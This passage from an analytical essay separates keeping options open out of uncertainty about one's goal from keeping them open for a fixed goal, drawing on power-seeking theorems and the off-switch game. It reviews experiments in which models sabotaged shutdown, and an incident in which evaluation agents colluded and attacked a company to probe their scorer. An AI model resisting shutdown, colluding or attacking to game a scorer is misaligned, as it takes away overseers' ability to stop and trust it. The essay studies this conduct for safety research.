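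Both parts depend on what the agent wants. It has a goal-driven reason to keep the folder only because it has a use for the index, and a reason to wait for news about the system only because it cares whether the records open on the new server. For the split to be accurate, the early news must also cover everything the agent expects to learn before it converts the folder. If the agent were also waiting to hear whether the index was intact, and the early news covered only the system, the calculation could count some of the value of waiting as goal-driven.

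## Whether the power-seeking theorems run the two together

Kreps's formula for the value of a menu and the POWER formula of Turner and colleagues have the same form. Both find the best available choice for each possible taste or goal, and then average the results. In POWER, a goal is a reward function R, and the menu is F(s), the set of visit distributions the agent can produce from state s. Apart from the adjustments for the current state and for scale, POWER is:

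E[max f · R], where the maximum is over every f in F(s)

Here f · R is the total discounted reward the agent collects if its visits follow f and its reward function is R.

Kreps used this average to describe a person who doesn't yet know what they will want, but the agents in the power-seeking theorems already know their goals. We can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other if we lose track of what the average represents.

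### Three meanings of one average

In the restaurant example, the woman values a restaurant that serves both steak and fish at 10 and one that serves only steak at 6. She would give up as much as 4 for the longer menu because she doesn't know which dish she will want, and the probabilities in the example describe her own uncertainty about that.

Now suppose 100 diners already know their tastes, and 60 want steak while 40 want fish. The earlier probabilities are now shares of a population. The two restaurants are still worth 10 and 6 on average, but no diner is uncertain. The steak lovers wouldn't give up anything for the longer menu, and the fish lovers want it only because it includes fish.

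The same numbers could also describe a host booking for one guest. The guest knows what they want, but the host knows only that 60% of such guests prefer steak. The host has a reason to book the restaurant that serves both, even if the guest would be just as happy at the other restaurant.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which fits the 100 diners. They describe their distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", which puts the analyst in the position of the host. Their example is someone about to deploy a system in a familiar environment without knowing the details of its reward. The agent is not unsure of its own goal in either case.

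The order of the two operations also matters, because averaging last assumes that the agent already knows its goal when it chooses a policy. An agent that will never learn its goal has to choose one policy for all the goals it might have. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, every policy then has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, and a state with a thousand options is worth no more to that agent than shutdown.

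The same effect appears in the version of POWER that Turner and colleagues define for non-optimal agents. In their example with five endings, an agent that acts at random whatever its reward function has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can find three endings has 3/4, and one that can find all five has 5/6. These agents lack knowledge of their environment rather than of their goals, but in both cases options are useless to an agent that can't match its choice to its goal.

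Empowerment, an earlier measure of an agent's control, doesn't require choosing which goals to average over. In a simple deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. But Turner and colleagues show that empowerment can give two positions the same score when only one of them lets the agent choose an early reward and a later reward independently. The score can also depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Their own measure handles these cases better, but it requires a distribution over goals.

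### Results that don't depend on uncertainty

Turner and colleagues say that their results "do not hinge on" an analyst's uncertainty about the agent's reward function. The theorems still apply if we know exactly which reward function the agent has, because "most" in the theorems refers to a count of rearranged rewards, and that count doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks each arrangement is.

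Suppose we know that the agent at the fork gets a reward of 1 in L1, a spot in the left room, and 0 everywhere else. There are eight ways to rearrange these rewards, one for each state that could hold the 1. For an agent that discounts later rewards, three arrangements favor going left, three favor going right, one favors shutdown, and one makes no difference because the reward is at the fork itself. The theorem requires only that at least as many arrangements favor going right as going left, so this tie satisfies it.

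But we also know that this agent will go left, because its reward is there. The count is still correct, but it adds nothing to our prediction of what the agent will do. So a prediction based on the theorem depends on uncertainty about the agent's reward, even though the theorem itself does not.

The count and the prediction coincide for an observer who thinks that each state's reward is independent and has the same distribution. Rearranging the states leaves this observer's beliefs unchanged, so there is only one arrangement to count, and the observer should think the right room at least as likely to be optimal as the left. An observer who knows what designers usually reward can't rely on this symmetry.

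### More POWER, but optimal for fewer goals

In Proposition B.1, Turner and colleagues give a case in which one action leads to more POWER than another but is optimal less often. The first action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

A simple map gives the same numbers. An agent starts at a fork. If it goes north, it reaches a cabin, where it can stay as long as it likes or walk on to a junction. If it goes north-east, it reaches the junction directly. From the junction, it must enter one of two towns, which it can never leave. Each place has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about the long run.

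From the cabin, the agent can end up in any of three places, and the highest of three random rewards averages 3/4. From the junction it can reach only the two towns, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. The cabin therefore has more POWER.

Now suppose the agent already knows its goal. A third of the time, the cabin is the best of the three places, so the agent goes north and stays there. Otherwise one of the towns is best, and the agent can reach it by either route. It goes north-east because the northern route would put it in the cabin for a step, where the reward is lower than in the town.

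An agent that doesn't know its goal chooses differently, depending on whether it expects to learn:

| What the agent knows about its goal | Value of north per step | Value of north-east per step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it already | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal | North for 1/3 of goals, north-east for 2/3 |
| Will learn it after one step | 3/4 | 2/3 | North |
| Will never learn it | 1/2 | 1/2 | Indifferent |

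The agent that expects to learn goes north even though it thinks a town is probably best. If the cabin turns out to be best, having it available is worth an extra 1/4 per step on average. That happens a third of the time, so going north gains 1/12 per step, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. If a town turns out to be best, the agent has lost only one step by going north.

The two measures can rank actions differently because POWER depends on how much better an action is for each goal, while optimality probability depends on how many goals favor it. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median. Here, going north is much better for a minority of goals and only slightly worse for the majority.

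The result holds even for an impatient agent. At discount rate γ, the cabin's POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12 and the junction's is 2/3, so an agent that will learn its goal after one step prefers north whenever γ is above zero.

If the agent won't learn its goal until after two steps, it prefers north more strongly. At the junction, it would have to pick a town before knowing which was better, so north-east would be worth only 1/2. In the cabin, it could wait for the information and still get 3/4. POWER overstates the junction's value to this agent because it is calculated as if the agent knew its goal on arrival.

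Proposition B.4 shows that the disagreement isn't limited to one distribution, because an action can lead to at least as much POWER for most distributions without being optimal at least as often for most distributions. On the map, everything reachable from the junction is also reachable from the cabin, so in the long run the cabin has at least as much POWER whatever the distribution. Yet north-east is optimal more often when rewards are random and independent.

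The disagreement arises because the two routes lead to some of the same places. If north-east led to two other towns that the agent couldn't reach from the cabin, the POWER values would still be 3/4 and 2/3, but north would be optimal for 60% of goals. Turner and colleagues think such forks, where each action leads to a separate set of outcomes, are reasonably common when actions are irreversible. At such forks, an agent that knows its goal and one that is about to learn it will often do the same thing, for different reasons.

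### Whose beliefs Thorstad means

Thorstad describes the theorems in terms of credences, or degrees of belief, about the reward function. He sometimes describes these as credences "we might have" and sometimes attributes them to the agent. He also says that agents generally have credences over possible reward functions and use them to derive a credence that any given act is optimal. The agents in the theorems have no doubts about their reward functions, although the same notation could describe an agent that does.

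The change matters when we ask which act is probably optimal. Before it learns its goal, the agent at the fork gives north-east a 2/3 probability of being optimal, but it still goes north if it expects to learn the goal. An observer can use optimality probability to predict what an agent that knows its goal will do, but an uncertain agent can't rely on it to decide what to do.

Thorstad's premise-shifting objection is that avoiding shutdown falls short of disempowering humanity. The objection doesn't depend on whose credences are involved. An agent that isn't sure whether its task is to save the whales or drink green tea would like to be in a good position to do both, but that doesn't show it would take control from people to get there.

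His Dreamland objection also still applies, but it now concerns the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an uncertain agent can enter either Dreamland, with its 98 harmless states, or a room with two spots, and will learn its goal on arrival. If it thinks the dream states' rewards are independent, Dreamland is worth about 0.99 per step and the room 2/3. If it thinks all the dream states are equally good, Dreamland is worth 1/2 and the agent prefers the room. Someone still has to specify which states could differ in value, but for this agent that depends on its beliefs, not on how an analyst models the states.

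The objection about motivation depends most on the choice. The agent in Thorstad's example knows that it values shutdown most, so he is right that rearrangements of its values don't influence it. But if an agent is uncertain about its reward function, the ones it thinks it might have do influence what it does.

Suppose such an agent values shutdown at 3. It knows that one spot in the right room is worth 5 and the other 0, but not which is which. If it will never find out, the room is worth 2.5 per step, so the agent shuts down. If it expects to find out once it is inside, the room is worth 5, so the agent stays on. Here the two possible goals explain the agent's decision because they are part of its beliefs.

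An agent that is 90% sure shutdown is best will not behave like one that is 90% sure the right room is best, however many rearrangements of its beliefs favor the room. Thorstad's objection therefore applies to the count of rearrangements, even when the credences are the agent's own, but not to POWER calculated from the beliefs of an agent that expects to learn its goal.

### What each theorem is about

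The theorems about which actions are optimal concern how many goals, or distributions over goals, favor an action. The agent in them always knows its goal, so none of them describes a motive for keeping options open. The theorems about POWER can describe one, but only if we treat the distribution over goals as an agent's beliefs about a goal it is about to learn.

| Result | What it concerns |
|---|---|
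| Propositions 6.6 and 6.12: states with more options tend to have more POWER | The average value of a position; a motive only for an agent about to learn its goal |
| Proposition 6.9, on POWER | The same, for a choice between two actions |
| Proposition 6.9, on optimality | A count of goals or distributions |
| Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14: where patient agents tend to end up | A count of goals or distributions |
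| Propositions B.1 and B.4 | Cases in which more POWER doesn't mean being optimal more often |
| Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem | A count of settings of a decision procedure |
| The off-switch theorem | The motive of an agent that is unsure of its objective |

Gallow's and Tarsney's results about random agents mostly belong with the counts, since each agent already knows its utilities. An agent can also be unsure about the world, and any preference for waiting to learn more about it is part of the agent's own reasoning, but the agent is still not uncertain about its goals.

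The two reasons for keeping options open are therefore distinct in the formal results, but some of the wording makes them easy to confuse. Turner and colleagues define an action as seeking power if it leads to states with more POWER. By that definition, an agent that goes north to spend the rest of its time in the cabin is seeking POWER, even though it has no use for either town. "Seek" here describes where the action leads, while in ordinary English it would describe what the agent is trying to get.

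"Tend" can mislead in a similar way. When Turner and colleagues write that patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "generally" refers to the range of possible goals. It doesn't mean that any one agent has an inclination to resist that it might sometimes overcome. An agent whose goal is best served by shutdown has no such inclination.

The title of Proposition 6.9 adds to the difficulty by combining the claim that keeping options open tends to be POWER-seeking with the claim that it tends to be optimal. Both are true under the proposition's conditions, but only the first matters directly to an agent waiting to learn its goal. Turner and colleagues leave partially observable environments to future work, so none of their theorems covers an agent that learns about its own reward function.

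### Does uncertainty make it safe to keep options open?

An agent that is uncertain about its goal may resist shutdown, as an agent with a fixed goal can. Uncertainty gives it reason to avoid mistakes it can't undo. This caution is what we want when the agent is deciding whether to delete a folder, but it may regard its own shutdown as one of those mistakes.

Suppose an agent is unsure of its reward function and expects to learn it at the next step, whatever it does. From the definition of POWER, the value of an action is then:

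current reward + γ × (expected reward in the next state) + γ²/(1 − γ) × (expected POWER of the next state)

POWER here is an average over the agent's own beliefs. If γ is 0.99, POWER gets 99 times as much weight as the reward in the next state. If the actions have the same expected next reward, the agent always chooses the one that leads to the most POWER. By contrast, an agent that knows its goal seeks POWER only as far as that goal requires, and on the map most such agents reject the action with more POWER.

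Adding shutdown to the map shows that uncertainty can make agents more likely to avoid it. Suppose the agent can shut down at the fork but not later, and the reward for shutdown is another random number between 0 and 1. A quarter of the agents that know their goals would then shut down. Among agents with the same uncertainty that expect to learn their goals after one step, none would shut down, because they expect a reward of 1/2 from shutdown and 3/4 from going north.

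If the agents could also shut down from the cabin, they would still go north first to find out what their goal was, and a quarter of them would then switch themselves off. So these agents may only be postponing shutdown, but that doesn't help people who need to stop them now.

Turner and colleagues also prove an upper limit on POWER, which an agent reaches if it can get to any state in one step and stay there. That position would be ideal for an agent waiting to learn its goal, because it could then achieve whatever goal it learned. They show that two states have nearly equal POWER if a patient agent can move between them in one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An uncertain agent would therefore have little reason to resist steps it could easily undo, and much more reason to resist permanent ones.

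*Corrigibility thoughts I* explains why it isn't enough for designers to give an agent a general preference for flexibility instead. Its example is an AI that makes paperclips but might later have its goal changed to making staples. One option would let the AI score 100 on whichever goal it ends up with. Another would let it score 101 if it keeps the paperclip goal, but at best −999,000 if the goal changes. The second option leaves a wider range of outcomes open, so a preference for flexibility alone would favor it. An agent that averaged over both goals would choose it only if the chance of a change was less than about one in a million.

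This is a good argument against counting outcomes, but not against averaging over goals, which gives the sensible answer here. Still, an agent that assigned zero probability to the staple goal would take the disastrous option for one extra point.

### When people know the goal

The agents on the map learn their goals by themselves, and nobody else has useful information about those goals. The best reply to the argument against uncertainty is that people often know something about what an agent should want. An order to shut down can then be evidence that shutdown is best, as in the off-switch game.

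Suppose that a person at the fork orders the agent to shut down, and the agent gives a probability *q* to the order being informed. An informed person gives the order only if shutdown is the best of the four endings. Otherwise the order has nothing to do with the agent's goal. The agent's decision then depends on what it can find out for itself:

| What the agent can do | When it obeys |
|---|---|
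| It can't learn its goal by itself | Whenever *q* is above 0 |
| It will learn its goal after one step, but can't shut down later | When *q* is above 5/9, or about 56% |
| It will learn its goal after one step, and can still shut down later | Only when *q* is almost 1 |

If the order is informed, shutdown is worth 4/5 on average, and the other three endings average 2/5. If the order is uninformed, the agent loses nothing by obeying. An agent that has no better evidence and can't learn anything more should therefore obey, even if it thinks the order is probably uninformed.

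If an agent that can learn its goal stays on, it gets the best of the other three endings. Staying on is worth 3/5 if the order is informed and 3/4 if it isn't, while obeying is worth 4/5 if the order is informed and 1/2 if it isn't. The two choices are equally good when *q*, the probability that the order is informed, is 5/9. This agent is as uncertain about its goal as one that can't learn, but it needs a higher *q* before it will obey.

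An agent that can check its goal and still shut down later gets 4/5 by checking, whether or not the order is informed. It loses almost nothing by ignoring the order for one step. This is a small version of the problem described in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, where the AI would rather study people's preferences than let people act on them.

Checking may do harm, however, as Russell pointed out in his reply to Yudkowsky. If the agent is 90% sure that the order is informed, obeying is worth 0.77 per step and checking is worth 0.8. It would obey at once if it expected staying on to cause a loss of more than 0.03 per step. But if its beliefs leave out the harm that led the person to give the order, it won't account for that loss and will keep checking.

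## Telling the two apart in behaviour

An agent that ignores an order to shut down may be checking whether the order is right or trying to finish a job. To find out which, an observer has to change something that would affect its behaviour under only one of these explanations.

Suppose two agents each look after a nearly full server that contains a folder named backup_2023. The first agent doesn't know whether the archive holds a second copy. With the same payoffs as before, deleting the folder now is worth 4 to it on average, and waiting a day for the archive list is worth 9. The second agent has no doubts, but tomorrow it must run a migration program that reads the folder from this server, so a copy in the archive wouldn't help. Deleting the folder is also worth 4 to this agent, and keeping it is worth 9. Both agents keep the folder, and each would accept a further loss of up to 5 to do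 so.

### Six tests

The simplest test is to reveal the missing fact early. If someone tells both agents that the archive holds a second copy, the first has nothing left to wait for and deletes the folder, while the second still needs the folder and keeps it. But if they learn that there is no second copy, both keep the folder and the test doesn't tell them apart.

An observer who can't choose what news the agents receive can cancel the archive list instead. The first agent then gains nothing by waiting, so it deletes the folder even though it is as unsure as before. The cancellation gives the second agent no reason to change its behaviour, because it never needed the list.

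The observer can also change the agent's goal without changing what it knows. If the company calls off the migration, the second agent no longer needs the folder and deletes it, while the first keeps waiting. The first agent must still care about losing the only copy, or it will delete the folder too. This test is harder to run on an agent that is unsure of its own objective, because anything people tell it about a new goal is also evidence about what they want, and so changes what it knows.

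Both agents would give up as much as 5 to keep the folder, so an observer can't tell them apart with a single offer. The observer has to repeat the offer as the agents' beliefs change. Once the first agent is 80% sure that a second copy exists, it will give up only 1.4 more to wait, and at 95% it won't wait at all. If it is still only 50% sure but the list is right only 75% of the time, it will give up 1. The second agent will give up 5 in every case.

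Whether an uncertain agent accepts shutdown depends partly on how it can learn its objective. If it expects to learn the objective by itself, it may avoid shutdown until it has done so. If only people can supply the information, it has reason to let them decide, while an agent with a fixed goal still resists any decision that would interfere with that goal. To test why an agent defers, the observer can tell it that the person's answer will come from a coin toss. An agent that favors acting, and was deferring only to learn something, will now go ahead. One that still waits is probably following a rule to ask first.

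Finally, the observer can watch what each agent does once the goal is complete. After the migration, the second agent can delete the folder. The first still waits for its list, however much other work it has finished. This test doesn't work on an agent whose goal can never be completed, such as one that earns reward for every hour it runs.

| Test | Agent waiting to learn | Agent with a fixed goal |
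|---|---|---|
| Reveal a fact that favors the irreversible step | Takes the step | Keeps the option |
| Rule out any further information | Acts on its best guess | Keeps the option |
| Remove the goal's use for the option, with the same doubts and stakes | Keeps the option | Drops the option |
| Charge for keeping the option | Pays less as it becomes more certain | Pays the same |
| Make people the only source of information | Defers if it thinks they are well informed | Defers only if that serves its goal |
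| Complete the goal | Keeps the option until it learns | Drops the option |

### What choices leave open

These tests can show that an agent is waiting for information, but not how uncertain it is. Suppose the first agent has confidence *p* that a second copy exists, and would lose *L* by deleting the only copy. It then prefers waiting to deleting at once by (1 − *p*)*L* − 1. This equals 5 if the agent is 50% sure and would lose 12, 90% sure and would lose 60, or 99% sure and would lose 600. Someone who saw only how strongly the agent preferred to wait couldn't tell serious doubt from slight doubt about something very valuable.

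Kreps's restaurant menus have the same problem, and even the richer choices that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini studied don't show how likely a person thinks they are to have each taste. In the folder example, an observer could learn more by offering the agent a bet on what the archive holds, as long as the agent values the prize equally whatever is there. But an agent that is unsure of its own objective may not know what the prize is worth.

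The tests also assume that the agent has something like beliefs and goals. A trained network may instead have learned to leave folders alone when their names contain "backup". It would then keep the folder under every test, or change its behaviour when someone rewords an instruction without adding information.

Many motives can often lead to the same action, as Gerson and Aditya observe in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that a model might delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding, without purposely acting against anyone's wishes. *Model Incrimination* uses six test environments to practice telling a model's possible motives apart, and begins each investigation by listing hypotheses about the cause.

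### The shutdown experiments

The best-known experiments on language models come from Palisade Research. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave each model a set of simple math problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, which let it go on to finish the problems.

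The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, because a model couldn't finish the problems after being shut down. Schlatter and colleagues therefore wrote four clearer versions, which in effect supplied the missing fact of which instruction comes first. Resistance fell but didn't disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

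Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar experiment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown. A model that first looked at the files or tried to save its work didn't count. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,000 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Complied |
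|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The third condition supplies the missing fact, and the last lets the model complete its goal first. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance in this environment. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have resisted replacement, and finishing the math problems shouldn't have stopped it from resisting shutdown.

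Ambiguity alone doesn't make this a case of keeping options open out of uncertainty. The model would also have to stay on because it expected to learn more about what the user wanted. But whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. It seems to have guessed that the math came first and stayed on to do it, which is goal-driven behaviour.

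The clearer instruction also has the same problem as any change of goal, because it may have told the model what the user had wanted all along or given it a different goal. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model could see that staying on was useful and still care more about following explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing "narrow" instrumental convergence, in which a model stays on for its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that it might acquire in training. He thought the narrow kind, together with instruction-following, explained all the results. The commenter saw no real difference between the two and expected the same reasoning to apply to more situations as models improved. In both accounts the model stays on to finish its task, and an experiment with one short task can't show how far that reasoning would extend.

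One of Palisade's results is harder to explain by the task alone. Schlatter and colleagues warned some models that the computer held their only copy, so they would never run again if it shut down. Every model tested this way resisted shutdown substantially more with the warning than without it. A model that cares only about its current problems loses nothing extra if it never runs again. But the researchers consider the warning especially unrealistic and think the models probably recognized the situation as fictional, so the models may have been playing a part.

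A commenter on that post came closer to changing the goal directly. The new prompt awarded points for finishing the problems, but once a shutdown notice arrived, only shutting down would earn points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown and codex-mini did so once. With the warning about never running again, no model avoided it in more than 2 runs. The commenter had adjusted the prompt while testing o4-mini and codex-mini, so o3 is the fairest test, and it never avoided shutdown with or without the warning. This supports the view that these models were trying to complete whatever they took the task to be.

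*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives figures from a larger study that the Palisade researchers published in 2026. The three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply in the user's message cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction said to comply even if that interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

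Neither a missing fact nor a fixed goal fully explains why models' resistance to shutdown varied with the wording and placement of the instruction. If a model had lacked only the fact that shutdown came first, any clear statement of it should have worked. But Google DeepMind found Palisade's clarified prompts less effective than its own, even in the same environment. Schlatter and colleagues found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, although OpenAI trains its models to give those priority over the user's. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance rates of up to 97% in Palisade's experiments despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

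BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, shows the effect of prompt wording on a small scale. With Palisade's prompt, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, although its instructions were to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs.

Thorstad objects that the Palisade study used one task, that no model could do significant harm in it, and that the shutdown resistance came largely from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. They matter less for identifying a model's motives, which depends on comparing its behaviour under different conditions.

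### Later models

He and colleagues (2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for instrumental goals, in a paper on whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) describe the benchmark as narrow and say it mixes what models can do with what they tend to do. A count of instrumental behavior can serve as a baseline for the six tests, but telling whether an agent keeps its options open because of uncertainty or a fixed goal requires changing one condition at a time.

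Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do this for ten models on seven office-style tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a virtual machine shuts down. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, like interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut, or tried to, in 86 of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

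In the comparison closest to a change of goal, the shortcut was still permitted but no longer helped with the task. This reduced its use from about 8% of runs to 0.5%, as expected of an agent pursuing the task. An agent that liked extra resources or running time for their own sake would have kept taking them.

Another comparison varies what the agent loses by not taking the shortcut. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could no longer complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. Most models that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first, which also suggests they were pursuing the result.

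In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut 13 times in 18 when the official route was blocked. That fell to 4 in 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem to people. A simple reminder of the policy had the same effect, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the models were deferring to someone better informed.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether doubt about a shutdown request explains resistance to it. They insert the request into a recording of an agent's work and see how a model responds. The model can check a digital signature to confirm whether the request comes from its trusted operator. They tested seven models on two software benchmarks and on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. Models failed to comply most often on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of cases. The rate was 1.4%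 for the developers' sessions and 0.8% for the other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

In earlier runs on the two benchmarks, the models had no way to check. The researchers also hid fake requests in files and query results, where the right response was to keep working. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Didn't comply, could check | Didn't comply, couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
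|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 behaves much like an agent that doubts where the request came from. It often kept working when it couldn't check the source, almost never obeyed a fake request, and always complied with a genuine one when it could check. But the signature check came with instructions that named the trusted operator and listed stopping as a permitted reply, so some of the improvement may be due to those instructions rather than to the information the check provided.

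Qwen's doubts are less convincing. In 38.6% of all non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the model called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. An agent holding back to find out whether the request was genuine should have used this check, which was available and took almost no effort.

Some models also failed to comply after learning that the request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, and doubt about the request's source can't explain them. In a SWE-bench case, Kimi verified a request and then asked for a delay because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". A goal-driven agent would do the same when it was about to reach its goal. In the runs with a signature check, compliance was highest on all three datasets when the model was told that the task had been cancelled,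 which left it nothing to finish.

The stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, and Biyani and colleagues don't treat them as proof of motive. Their method also tests only goals given in the models' instructions, and it wouldn't detect an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a shutdown request.

Migliarini and colleagues (2026) change the model's stake in a decision while keeping the facts the same. According to *Existential Indifference*, the model judges whether to replace one AI system with another, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. They infer a bias toward self-preservation if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent costs when it would be the replacement. Missing information can't easily explain such a reversal, although the model might just be playing the role it was given.

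### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

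Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had found an illegitimate way to produce the right answers. They didn't know exactly how the scorer would judge those answers, but they believed it would check how they had obtained them and reject any obtained illegitimately. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

Uncertainty about the objective may have led to overreach here. If an agent's objective is to get a passing score, the scorer's rules determine what counts as success, so an agent that doesn't know the rules is partly unsure what it should be trying to do. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others.

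But METR also found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so they were not mainly uncertain about what people wanted. They are better described as having a fairly fixed goal, to pass, and being unsure how the scorer would respond to their answers. Like the oil company drilling to find out what is there, they saw a drastic action as a way to learn, so their uncertainty gave them a reason to act rather than hold back. METR's judgment of their motive is tentative because it delegated much of the analysis of more than a thousand long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

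Telling the agents that the scorer would accept the answers they already had would help to test this interpretation. They would then have no need to investigate the scorer. If their goal was to pass, they would submit those answers, which would be cheating but would not involve attacking anyone.

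## Training caution that depends on uncertainty

An agent that holds back only when it is unsure needs a way to represent its uncertainty and a reason to act on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides neither, because it trains an agent on one reward function, which the agent treats as settled even in situations its designers never considered. Since 2017, researchers have tried several ways to build in uncertainty, at first mostly in small simulated worlds. Some of these agents are cautious because they plan for the worst case, and others because they expect to learn something.

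### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She has thought only about grass and dirt, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

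Their robot instead treats Alice's function, the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. It considers many possible true reward functions and works out how likely Alice would have been to write this proxy if each were the true one:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned by following the proxy in the training world)

β measures how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing reward functions. The training world contains no lava, so a reward function that penalizes lava and one that ignores it explain her proxy equally well. The robot ends up fairly sure about the reward for grass but unsure about the reward for lava.

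Suppose a company gives its agent 1 point for each gigabyte freed and tests it on servers that hold only caches and logs. The company might want deleted backups to earn the same reward, or it might want to subtract 5 points for each gigabyte of backup deleted. Both possibilities fit the tests equally well, so the agent's probabilities for them don't change from their starting values, say 90% and 10%. Deleting a 12-gigabyte backup would then earn either 12 or −60 points, for an expected reward of 4.8. An agent that maximizes expected reward and can't learn more will delete the backup.

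Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and score each step of a route by whichever function rated that step lowest. In the backup example, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one function that penalizes the deletion, in which case the agent keeps the folder.

They tested the method on maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, then added lava to 5% of the squares. The robot avoided lava more often than one that took the proxy reward literally. It did so even without a lava detector, when Alice had fitted her reward directly to 50 raw measurements of the terrain. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to infer the possible rewards from behavior planned on the classifier's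 labels, which made it harder to work out what to be unsure about.

This robot's caution depends on its uncertainty about what lava is worth, not on any prospect of learning more, so it would avoid lava just as firmly if it knew it would never find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expected that doing better would depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later built on the method.

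### Caution from disagreement

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues wanted an agent to discover the cautious action for itself. Their agent looks at a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a wrong answer. It can also choose an eleventh action that always earns 0.25. The researchers think of this action as asking for help, but they don't tell the agent that.

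They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, each with different starting weights and a different order of training images. The networks make similar predictions for digits, and for the eleventh action because its reward never changes. Their predictions differ for images unlike the training images, and the agent uses that difference to measure its uncertainty. It repeatedly draws *N* networks, picks the *k* that predict the lowest reward for its current policy, and changes the policy to increase the reward those *k* predict.

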